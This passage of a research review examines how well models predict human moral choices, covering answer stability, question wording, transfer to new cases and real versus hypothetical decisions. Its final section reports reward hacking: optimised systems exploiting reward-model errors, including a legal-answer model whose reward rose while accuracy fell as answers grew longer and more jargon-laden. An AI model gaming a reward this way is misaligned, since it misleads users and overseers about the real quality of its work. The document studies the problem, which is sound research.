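The ceiling also depends on what information the model has. For the question that split participants 52.9% to 47.1%, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can be right at most 53% of the time. A model that makes a separate prediction for each person could reach 86%.

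The stability of people's answers limits how accurately a model can predict them. The best of the rival kidney models predicted about 90% of answers in Study Two, and *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) reports between 86% and 92% for models of what appear to be the same surveys. Average stability across the six repeated questions in Study Two was 93.1%. If those questions were typical, the most any model could improve on guessing, which is right 50% of the time, would be about 43 percentage points. A model with 90% accuracy would have achieved 40 of those points, or 93% of the possible improvement. But the researchers picked the six questions to be unusually easy or unusually divisive, and nobody measured stability on the rest.

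A model can reach the accuracy ceiling and still be overconfident. Suppose patient A is chosen 86% of the time, and one model gives that choice a probability of 86% while another gives it 99%. The models are equally accurate, but their average negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better, are 0.40 and 0.65. The second model scores only slightly better than a coin toss, at 0.69, because it assigns near certainty to a preference that wavers.

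### Changed answers or changed minds?

Boerstler and colleagues also checked whether people's overall way of deciding was stable. They fitted a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to each participant's answers from each session. They used these models to predict the answer to every possible comparison (5.76 million in Study Two) and counted how often two models agreed.

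| Average agreement between models of | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Different sessions of one person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different sessions of a simulated rule-follower | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The simulated rule-follower in Study Two gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, broke ties by dependents, and then used the other features in turn. Its rules never changed, but the models trained on its answers still made different predictions for 11% of comparisons, because 60 answers are too few to learn the rules exactly. Predictions differed more often between models of real participants, and Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

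The comparison with the rule-follower is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule-follower also never makes a random choice. A person with fixed weights and ordinary inconsistency would fall below 88% too. A fairer comparison would simulate participants with fixed weights and realistic choice consistency, as in a recovery test. The small gap between people's agreement with themselves and with others is also partly due to the method, because the comparison between people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, and those models contained less noise than the ones fitted to single sessions.

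In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with up to five sessions and patients who differed in eight features. They analysed answers from the 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question, and they did so more often when more features conflicted.

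This study can say more about whether people's preferences really moved. If answers vary only by chance, models of the first and last sessions should agree as well as models of neighbouring sessions. If preferences drift, agreement should fall as the gap between sessions grows. It did fall, but only slightly, with a correlation of −0.12. (The paper's text calls this correlation positive, which is a slip.)

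Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on both response stability and model stability, and proposed a different mechanism for each pattern:

- People with stable answers, whether or not their models were stable, came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them.
- People with unstable answers but stable models used many features and kept giving them much the same weight. Juggling so many features may be why they wavered.
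- People who were unstable on both measures used the most features, and the weights in their models changed a lot between sessions. They may have judged each case separately or answered partly at random.

The evidence for the last mechanism is not strong. The researchers measured the change in weights by adding up the differences from one session to the next, so the total can only grow. Its correlation of 0.74 with the session number therefore doesn't show that these people's values were changing. Random answers would also make the fitted weights vary between sessions, even if the person's real weights never changed.

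The least stable people were also the hardest to predict. Bradley-Terry models with neural scores, each fitted to one person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an old and small language model, trained on everyone's answers together, but this model did worse for every group. Better models could not close these gaps completely, because the more people contradict themselves, the lower the maximum accuracy any model can reach in predicting their answers.

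When the researchers fitted models to one session and tested them on later ones, the error rate for the least stable group also rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was clear for three of the four training sessions. For models fitted to the first session, the paper's regression implies an error of about 27% after 10 questions and 31% after 240. Constant random noise would not produce this rise, so it could reflect real change, but participants may also have become more careless. Researchers could check this by fitting a new model to some answers from a late session and testing it on others from that session. If it predicted those answers as well as the first-session model predicted answers from the first session, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation.

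*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) looked for reasons behind changes in people's moral judgments. The study asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, and asked them again about a week later. On average, 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other. That corresponds to a stability of roughly 92%, not 86%, if stability is the chance that someone gives their usual answer on any one occasion. Someone who is 86% stable in this sense would give different answers on two occasions 24% of the time. A change of mind based on reasons should last, but in a third session, people who had changed before were more likely to change again. Only about 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it.

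### What the choices cannot settle

Suppose one participant picks patient A in five sessions and patient B in the next five, while another alternates between them. Both are 50% stable, but because their answers come in a different order, a developer could sensibly update the model of the first participant and treat the second as undecided.

The order doesn't show why the first participant changed. This person may have thought harder about what a kidney is worth to each patient, or may have got tired and stopped reading most of the features. Keswani and colleagues raise the same problem about the people who came to rely on fewer features. Their early answers are the better guide to their values if they were tired, but their later answers are better if they had worked out what mattered to them. The choices could be the same in both cases, so the researchers argue that developers also need to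 collect people's reasons.

Asking people how they make moral choices may not be enough either, because even someone with very consistent answers can describe a policy they don't follow. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The people with the most stable answers gave ratings that matched their fitted models least well, apparently because they rated many features as important but used only a few. This difference was borderline (p = 0.05) and did not appear when participants ranked the features instead, so it is weak evidence.

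### Why close calls are both useful and unstable

In a weighted model with choice consistency fixed at 1, the information that one answer gives about a feature's weight is:

information = x² × p(1 − p)

Here x is the difference between the two patients on that feature, and p is the probability of choosing patient A. For a given x, the information is greatest when p is 0.5. At p = 0.99 it is about 25 times smaller, because the answer is almost certain in advance. The probability that two independent answers disagree is 2p(1 − p). Both formulas contain p(1 − p), so the questions that reveal most about a person's weights are also the ones that person is most likely to answer differently next time.

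If people's answers vary only in the way the model assumes, asking more questions will solve the problem. The variation is more serious if something else is also influencing the answers. Suppose a tired participant adds 0.3 to the score of whichever patient is on the left. This raises the chance of choosing that patient from 50% to 57% in an evenly balanced question, but only from 99% to 99.3% in a very one-sided question. Small irrelevant influences therefore most distort the answers to evenly balanced questions, which are the answers the estimated weights depend on most.

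Boerstler and colleagues suggest that participants may also give unstable answers to close calls because they are indifferent. Someone who always thinks that two patients have equal claims, and picks either one, has a stable view that looks unstable in the data. Letting participants skip a dilemma, as in the later studies of the CNI model, would help identify these people.

Some participants may also have no view to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers who train language models on human ratings should check for this before deciding how to combine the ratings. A person torn between two strong considerations and a person who isn't paying attention might both choose the same option half the time, and a standard choice model treats them identically. In an analysis of two datasets of human ratings, removing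 the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters therefore matters a great deal, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because the filter could also remove thoughtful people who found the questions difficult, or groups whose values differ from the majority's.

### When the form of the question changes the answer

The repeated kidney surveys always asked the question the same way. A person could give the same answer in all ten sessions and still give the opposite answer to a different form of the question. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports such reversals in six studies of sacrificial dilemmas with 719 participants. A poster by the same group, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), gives many of the figures.

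In each pair of scenarios, someone either kills one person indirectly to save five others or kills one person with brutal violence to save 100. Participants who saw only one kind of scenario rated the indirect killing as more acceptable than the violent one (1.32 versus 0.13). When participants saw both together and could compare the numbers of lives saved, they rated the indirect killing 0.50 and the violent one 0.59. These two ratings are almost equal, so the disappearance of the large gap is a clearer result than the slight reversal.

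The type of task had a bigger effect. When participants had to choose which killing was more right, they favoured the violent one that saved 100 people in 60% of pairs. Other participants did a matching task, filling in a missing number to make the two actions equally right. Someone who answers that the violent killing would have to save 30 people implies that it is the better action if it saves 100. By this measure, people favoured the violent killing in 92% of pairs. If we treat these percentages as choice probabilities, a Bradley-Terry model would put the violent killing ahead by 0.4 log-odds in the choice task and 2.4 in the matching task.

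The difference also appeared when the same 134 students did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, with figures of 86% for matching and 53% for choosing or rating. Random inconsistency would not push the answers so strongly in one direction, and collecting more answers in either format would not remove the difference. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) found the same pattern for cancer treatments. In 85% of matching answers and 60% of choices and ratings, people favoured the treatment that saved more patients but left them with an unpleasant symptom. The paper's explanation is that matching makes people work with the numbers, while choosing and rating draw attention to vivid details such as pain.

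A small change in a question's wording can affect people's moral answers. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* describes an experiment in which 240 people answered either "Is it acceptable to…" or "Would you do…" about the same dilemmas. Their closeness to the victim influenced what they said they would do more than it influenced what they judged acceptable.

It is unclear which format, if any, reveals what people really value, but a developer can at least pick the one closest to the system's task. An allocation program compares patients side by side, so side-by-side choices are a reasonable basis for it. The task of a chatbot that judges one request at a time is closer to the experiments in which people saw one kind of scenario, so a model fitted to comparisons might not apply to it.

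### Allowing people to choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine survey gave people no way to say that a car should ignore age or sex. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between saving men and women, 87.7% chose women. When another group could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% chose that. A model fitted to the forced answers would score women almost 2 points higher than men, and a car that maximised the score would always save a woman over a man.

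The Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that the first two options mentioned killing, but the option of equal treatment did not. Bigman and Gray had also run a study with less attractive wording for equal treatment, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower on half of the questions in that study, although most people still preferred to ignore sex, fitness and social status.

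Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors to their website who used sliders to show how much each factor should count. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Most of these users still favoured saving younger people, larger groups and people who were crossing legally. On sex and fitness, the most common answer was equality, in line with the weak preferences in the original survey. The two sets of answers clearly conflicted only on social status, where people favoured high-status characters in their choices but equality on the sliders.

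The sliders are useful evidence because users didn't have to choose one side or the other. But the website set each slider's starting position from the user's earlier forced choices, rather than in the middle, and this may have pulled the final answers towards those choices. The results were similar among users who had moved the relevant slider, though the starting position could have influenced those users too.

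"Equal treatment" is also vague, because the car still has to hit someone. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced it with specific rules. Their 102 participants could have the car stay on course, choose at random or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Across three dilemmas, 76% accepted impartiality when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. Support for ignoring age depended heavily on how the researchers described the impartial option:

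| Impartial option for a young and an old person | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally | 77% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 61% |
| Follow a stated rule (average of the three) | 41% |

The samples also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. But a developer would conclude that most people want cars to ignore age from the top row alone, and the opposite from the bottom row alone. The figures for sex were 98%, 93% and 90%, so the preference for ignoring it is a much safer basis for a model.

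## Predicting moral choices in new situations

An AI system that acts on a model of moral choice will encounter people and dilemmas that no survey covered, so the model must predict choices for people, scenarios or conditions that differ systematically from the data it was fitted to. The usual random split into training and test data doesn't test this out-of-distribution prediction.

As explained in the first section, a random split of the kidney survey leaves all 28 questions in the fitting data. A program could therefore store the share of people who chose each patient in each pair, without using a model. It would predict the held-out answers about as well as any single model for the whole group, but it could not predict choices involving a patient aged 50.

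### A ladder of harder splits

Researchers can make the test harder by choosing what to hold out. The table runs roughly from easy to hard.

| Held out | What a failure can reveal |
|---|---|
| Some answers to the same questions | The model has fitted noise |
| All the answers of some people | The model has learned the habits of particular respondents |
| Some combinations of familiar features | Features affect each other in ways the model leaves out |
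| Values beyond the fitted range | The assumed shape of an effect, such as a straight line, is wrong |
| A whole kind of dilemma | Something matters there that didn't matter, or didn't vary, in the survey |
| Choices with real consequences | People don't do what they said they would |

Suppose we fit the kidney model only to patients with at most one drawback, and then use it to predict choices about a 70-year-old who drinks heavily. With the published weights, this patient scores −4.45, and the model predicts that people will choose them over a 70-year-old light drinker 12% of the time. If people care only half as much about drinking in older patients, they will actually choose the heavy drinker 27% of the time. A model with a separate score for each type of patient, like the one that supplied the kidney algorithm's scores, could not predict this choice.

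A survey that includes only two patient ages leaves open how to score a patient older than both, such as a 90-year-old. If the score changes in a straight line with age, the 90-year-old gets −3.63. If people only care whether a patient is old, the score is −2.42, the same as for a 70-year-old. Both versions match the survey equally well. But when the other patient is a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer, the straight line gives the 90-year-old a 41% chance of being chosen, and the other version gives 70%. To test this, researchers could survey people about five ages instead of two, fit the model to the answers about the four youngest, and predict the answers about the oldest.

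*Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* points out that most studies in moral psychology rely on a few very similar scenarios, which makes it doubtful how widely their results apply. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved a trolley problem into a more familiar setting. People's judgments in the standard version depend on the decision-maker's role, but this effect reversed in the familiar setting. A model fitted to the standard version would therefore have predicted the effect in the wrong direction.

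### Predicting without refitting

In a generalisation test, the researcher estimates a model's parameters in one condition and uses them, unchanged, to predict behaviour in another. The more common method is to fit both conditions together with one set of parameters and check whether the fit improves much when the parameters can differ between conditions.

The two methods give different results for the participant who refuses any offer of more than five shocks, however much money is offered. Suppose one condition pays 5 units of money and the other pays 15, and each has ten offers, from one shock to ten. In the first condition, a harm aversion of κ = 0.48 matches all ten answers. With κ fixed at that value, the model predicts that the participant will accept all ten offers in the second condition. The participant accepts only five, so the model is right half the time, no better than random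 guessing.

If we fit both conditions together, the best single κ is about 0.72, which matches 16 of the 20 answers. If we let κ differ between conditions, the formula matches all 20. The person's rule never changed and the formula is wrong, but a researcher might conclude from the better fit that this person becomes more averse to harm as the payment rises.

Robinson, Adelman and Yu (2026), in *Flexibility and misspecification in invariance testing*, argue that generalisation tests can be stronger than comparisons of fit because they are sensitive to a wrong formula as well as to a parameter that changes. Comparing fits only shows whether letting the parameters vary improves the fit, so a formula that fits equally badly either way can pass. A failed generalisation test doesn't show which problem caused the failure, but a developer still learns that estimates from small payments can't be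 trusted for large ones.

### Using a neural network to find missing principles

The Moral Machine dataset is large enough to show what a simple model of moral choice misses. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used 15.2 million of its decisions, all about an empty car that must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The paper's simple model gave each type of character a value, added up the values on each side, and subtracted penalties from a side if saving it required the car to swerve or if its pedestrians were crossing illegally. The paper compared this 22-parameter model with a neural network that had over 3,000 parameters and could combine the same information freely.

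The simple model predicted better than the network when there was little data. In an earlier version of the work, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), the network predicted better once it had more than about 100,000 decisions. This meant that people's choices contained regularities that the simple model was getting wrong.

The obvious way to find these regularities is to look for the dilemmas where the simple model misses the data by most. The trouble is that those misses include noise:

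average (data − model)² = average (truth − model)² + noise

When a dataset covers enough dilemmas, a model's largest errors mostly reflect noise in the data. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. The simple model had predicted 11.5%, and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the people, so the simple model was probably right and the data wrong. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for the dilemmas where the simple model's predictions differed most from the network's, rather than from the data.

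The largest differences involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. In one example from the earlier version, 77.9% of participants saved a pregnant woman over a cat. The network predicted 79.7%, but the simple model predicted 41.1% because its penalties for illegal crossing and swerving outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. The researchers added a principle that people should come before animals, and similar terms for other contrasts such as young against old. They then repeated the search three times.

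| Model | Accuracy on held-out choices |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values of characters only | 71.9% |
| Both (the simple model) | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts added | 76.0% |
| After three more rounds | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Looking up the actual answers to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The total gain was only 1.2 percentage points, even though the original model had predicted the wrong majority in some dilemmas about whether to save a person or a pet. Such errors barely affect overall accuracy when these dilemmas are a small part of the data, but they would matter a great deal in a self-driving car. The last row also overstates the highest accuracy a model could reach, because it was scored on the same answers it contains. A dilemma that only one person answered would count as perfectly predictable.

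The researchers then tested three of the discovered principles in preregistered experiments with new online participants:

- People protect criminals less than others. When the alternative was a dog, participants saved the criminal 11 to 28 percentage points less often than they saved other people. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.
- Crossing illegally counts less against children on their own than against a group that includes an adult. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons expected to show no difference showed none.
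- When there is no crossing signal, people give less benefit of the doubt to characters they value less. If such a character was in the car's path, participants treated them almost as if they were crossing illegally. All eight predictions held.

This is good evidence that the principles were not flukes of one dataset. But the new participants judged the same kind of car dilemma, so the experiments mainly tested the principles on new people. They don't show whether people would also give criminals less protection when allocating kidneys. The six contrasts call for particular caution because the Moral Machine's designers had built them into the survey. A term that applies only when the two sides differ by age may describe how people answer questions built around that contrast, but not how they would judge the mixed crowds a car is more likely to face.

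The simple model is easier to interpret than the network whose performance it matched. A developer can see from its weights that it gives criminals less protection, and can decide whether a car should do the same.

### When a larger dataset does not transfer

Transfer tests are most advanced in research on risky choice, meaning choices between gambles for money. The models used there have the same form as models of moral choice, so the same failures could easily recur when predicting moral choices.

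Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained models on two datasets, one from laboratory experiments with 446 participants and 150 pairs of gambles, and the other from online workers, covering more than 13,000 pairs. A neural network trained on the laboratory data predicted the share of people choosing each gamble with a typical error of 7 percentage points on held-out laboratory problems, but 17 points on the online ones. A network trained only on the online data had errors of 11 points on held-out online problems and 14 points on the laboratory ones, so it predicted laboratory choices less accurately than the first network despite having far more training data.

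The main difference seems to be noise. The online workers' choices were closer to 50-50, even when one gamble was plainly better. Thomas and colleagues adjusted the laboratory network by assuming that some online workers were guessing and the rest were choosing less reliably. These assumptions reduced its error on the online problems from 17 points to 12 and explained more than half of the difference between the datasets.

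If this explanation is right, the two groups may have wanted much the same things and differed mostly in how carefully they chose. A useful test for moral surveys would be to apply the feature weights from one sample to another and re-estimate only choice consistency. If the predictions are still poor, the samples probably differ in more than how carefully people chose.

### When structure helps and when flexibility wins

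*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) measured how well predictions carry over between 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. The participants had stated how much guaranteed money they considered as good as a gamble. The paper compared two economic theories, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, with two flexible machine-learning methods, one of them a random forest.

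Within a single group, the flexible methods were slightly better. Each had a lower error than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though the error of prospect theory was on average only 1.06 times that of the random forest. The researchers then fitted each model to one group and used it on another, with this measure of the result:

normalised transfer error = error of the transferred model / lowest error of any model fitted to the new group

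A value of 1 means nothing was lost. The middle 90% of results ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest therefore sometimes transferred as well as prospect theory, but its bad cases were much worse.

The flexible methods, including the random forest, had trouble mainly with new gambles rather than new people. Thirty of the groups came from a study that used nearly the same 27 gambles in 30 countries, and among those groups the raw transfer errors of all the methods were indistinguishable. If the random forest's trouble came from learning quirks of one group that other groups don't share, its errors would probably have been larger than the other methods' there too.

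Andrews and colleagues explain this with a small example. One group values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility has one parameter, for dislike of risk, and we can set it to match that answer. A decision tree, the building block of a random forest, matches it by predicting $3 for everything. If a second group values the same gamble at $4, both models are wrong by $1. Now take a gamble that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, which people value at $11. The tree still predicts $3, while expected utility predicts about $10.90. (The paper gives 10.8, from a parameter value that does not quite fit the original $3.)

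The composition of the training questions also made a large difference. In three groups of gambles, the prizes stayed the same and only the probabilities varied. When the researchers trained the models on one of these groups, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times otherwise. A kidney survey that uses two ages has similarly limited variation, which adding respondents would not fix. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap between the models.

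Building a theory into a machine learning model helps only if the theory is roughly right. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) combines machine learning with BEAST, a theory in which people respond mainly to average payoffs and to the chance of regretting a choice. The hybrid receives both BEAST's predictions and the separate ideas behind them as inputs, and learns from data how much to rely on each. On a collection of 15 experiments, BEAST alone captured only 36% of the predictable variation. The best existing theory, a version of prospect theory, captured 93.8%, and the hybrid captured 94.8%. Although BEAST's predictions were numerically far off, they still ranked the choices well, with a correlation of 0.82, and the hybrid could correct the remaining errors.

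Plonsky and colleagues also trained the hybrid on 14 of the experiments and had it predict the fifteenth, which had new participants. It captured 85% of the predictable variation on average. Some gambles appeared in more than one experiment, so another way to predict people's choices was to look up what participants in the other experiments had chosen. The hybrid's squared error was 10% lower than this lookup's, which no existing theory in the comparison matched. The published version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), concludes that theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful and the theory alone predicts poorly.

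Flexible models predict choices better than theory-based ones when the data cover the questions densely or the theories leave out too much. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, trained a neural network on over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games, and it predicted people's choices better than the leading theories. Theory also seems to help less when the questions are in words. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tried several ways of adding the behavioural theory BEAST to models that predict choices between gambles described in words, but models without any such theory did better.

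That is a warning for moral psychology, where most dilemmas are stories. Someone has to turn each story into features before a weighted-feature model can use it, and may leave out what matters. Language models can take the story itself as input, and Binz and colleagues report that Centaur generalises to new stories and new domains. But a kidney survey with a few dozen questions covers far too few cases for a flexible model to learn, from the answers alone, how people would judge an unfamiliar patient.

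### Hypothetical and real choices

Most models of moral choice rest on what people say they would do. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared this with what people did. In the laboratory, 192 students saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other one. They had 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button that would redirect a painful shock from the five mice to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation.

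Of the students who only read about the mice, 34% said they would not press the button, but only 16% of those in the laboratory did not press it. A developer could not correct a model for this difference with a single constant, because the researchers also found that students' views on hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did in the laboratory. All the students had rated how acceptable it was to sacrifice one to save several in ten such dilemmas. Each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of saying they would press the button by 2.14 among those who imagined the mice. Among those who saw the mice, each point multiplied the odds of pressing it by 1.35, which was not statistically significant.

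That second finding is weaker than it sounds. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 around the 1.35, so the link could have been as strong as in the imagined version. A Bayes factor of 5.6 favoured no link, but the analysis started from the assumption that even a twelvefold change in the odds was quite plausible, and an assumption that broad can make the result favour no link when a modest one exists. Timing may also have weakened the measured link, because the laboratory group rated the dilemmas one to two weeks before the real choice, whereas the others seem to have answered everything in one sitting. The laboratory participants were also, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come, although most reported feeling very uncomfortable.

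Colman, Gold and Pulford objected in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the study was not the first such comparison and that it used mice instead of human victims. Bialek (2019) rejected the suggestion that we learn little from hypothetical judgments. This matters for value learning because a considered judgment may express someone's values better than a decision made in 20 seconds.

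Members of the same team later ran the experiment with people, this time with real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 participants could let two people receive painful shocks or redirect the pain to a third. According to the paper, answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted the real choices moderately well. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Either way, hypothetical answers had some predictive value in the larger study, but a model that relied on them would still mispredict many individuals.

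Each participant then faced the same choice again, after watching the first shocks. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn adds that a person's first decision did not predict the second. About two thirds of people would repeat their choice even if their two decisions were unrelated, as long as, say, 79% picked the more popular option each time.

Participants also gave reasons that can't be captured by counting victims. Some thought that pain was easier to bear in company, and others did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) criticises the common practice of inferring a person's moral reasoning from the option they pick. These explanations suggest that the criticism is right, since someone who redirects the second shock may be trying to minimise pain or to make people take turns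 receiving it.

People don't always behave better when the stakes are real. According to Bostyn and colleagues' summary of *What we say and what we do*, people were more willing to hurt others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. A developer who trained a system on the real choices would be assuming that they reflected people's values, but the money may have tempted people to act against those values.

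The repeated shocks pose a more basic problem, because each option hurt the same number of people in the second round as in the first. A model that scores only those numbers must predict the same choice in both rounds, whatever weights it uses. To predict the switches, it would need data on who had already been hurt, which surveys of one-off dilemmas don't collect.

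## What changes when the model becomes a training target

In the tests described so far, researchers choose the questions. Once a model of moral choice becomes a training target, the AI system searches for the options that score highest, and these may be unlike anything in the survey. The system will also act on every pattern in people's choices, including ones they would rather not have.

### Why a maximiser finds a score's errors

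Suppose a system uses a fitted model to score 100 options that people would consider equally good, then picks the option with the highest score. Each score is the option's true value plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, so the model does not overrate or underrate options on average. Because the options are equally good, the system picks the one with the largest error. The largest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the model overrates the chosen option by that much on average. The figure is 1.5 with 10 options and 3.9 with 10,000.

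Held-out data would not reveal that the chosen option's score is too high, because the errors in a random sample still average zero. Picking one of several equally good options does no harm in itself. But a system may also use the score to decide whether an option's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and it would then accept those drawbacks for a benefit that doesn't exist.

Optimising can still help if the options differ in quality. Let the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring option out of 100 then has an average score of 3.5. Its average true value is about 1.8, compared with 0 for a random pick and 2.5 for the best option available. Choosing from more options would raise the true value further. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a model overrates every option by the same amount. The ranking is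 then perfect, so optimisation does no damage. The effect of optimisation therefore depends on whether the errors favour the kind of option it selects.

A rare flaw can be enough. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 combines a long apology with terrible advice, three standard deviations below average quality, and that a reward model scores it above everything else. The model scores all other answers perfectly. If a system generates several answers and gives the user the top-scoring one, the results are:

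| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one is an apology | Average true quality of the top-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | −3.0 |

This reward model picks the better of two random answers 99.8% of the time, but using it to choose from 1,000 answers is worse than picking one at random. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a similar case, where the reward is a good guide to ordinary outputs, but strong optimisation favours a rare output with an irrelevant feature that the reward overvalues.

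In the apology example, quality peaks at about 70 answers and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under very general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger. When quality rises and then falls, the paper calls the peak the hacking threshold. A developer could stop optimising there, but finding the threshold requires a measure of true quality other than the score.

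### What optimisation does to real reward models

In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of quality in language models, using a fixed reward model to stand in for people. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the result depends on the amount of preference data. They measure optimisation by K, the divergence between the system's new answers and its original ones. Picking the best of N answers gives K = ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 when N is 100. They proved that the average gain in true quality obeys:

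gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is small, the system stays close to its original answers and can't gain much. The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the proof assumes these comparisons provide no information about any others. Real reward models do generalise from one answer to another, so the formula needed an experimental test.

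Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. They trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then used the smaller models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true quality achieved grew roughly in line with √(ln M). If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only 40%. The fit was very close for the smallest reward models (R² = 0.992), but a curve in ln M without the square root fit almost as well (0.990). The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow only as fast as ln(pM), though a developer working with human values would have to guess p.

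Limiting K may not be enough. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a language model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The measured divergence was still below 0.01, so only a very strict limit could have prevented the drop in accuracy. By the end of training, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 questions and from wrong to right on only four. Its answers nevertheless looked more expert, because they were 86 words longer on average and had more citations and legal jargon.

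An average can also improve while a particular failure becomes more common. *CriticHack* (2026) found that robots trained on a reward model that judges images succeeded more often but also made one kind of mistake more often. A kidney program could agree with people more often overall while treating one small group of patients worse, so developers need to check such groups separately.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result?

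Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of answers they rank as people do. Accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark and then had each one pick the best of 16 answers on other tasks. The correlation between the two results was 0.87.

Training is harder to predict because it changes which answers the system produces. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model, those with benchmark scores between about 50 and 68 gave similar results. Some top-scoring reward models helped little because their developers had built them from a different base model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training results.

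*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain this. One reward model in the paper was 76% accurate on a standard set of answers but only 59% accurate on answers from the language model to be trained. Another, fitted to that language model's own answers, was 63% accurate on the standard set and 66% accurate on the language model's answers. The first would rank higher on a benchmark of standard answers, but Razin and colleagues found that reward models like it trained language models poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

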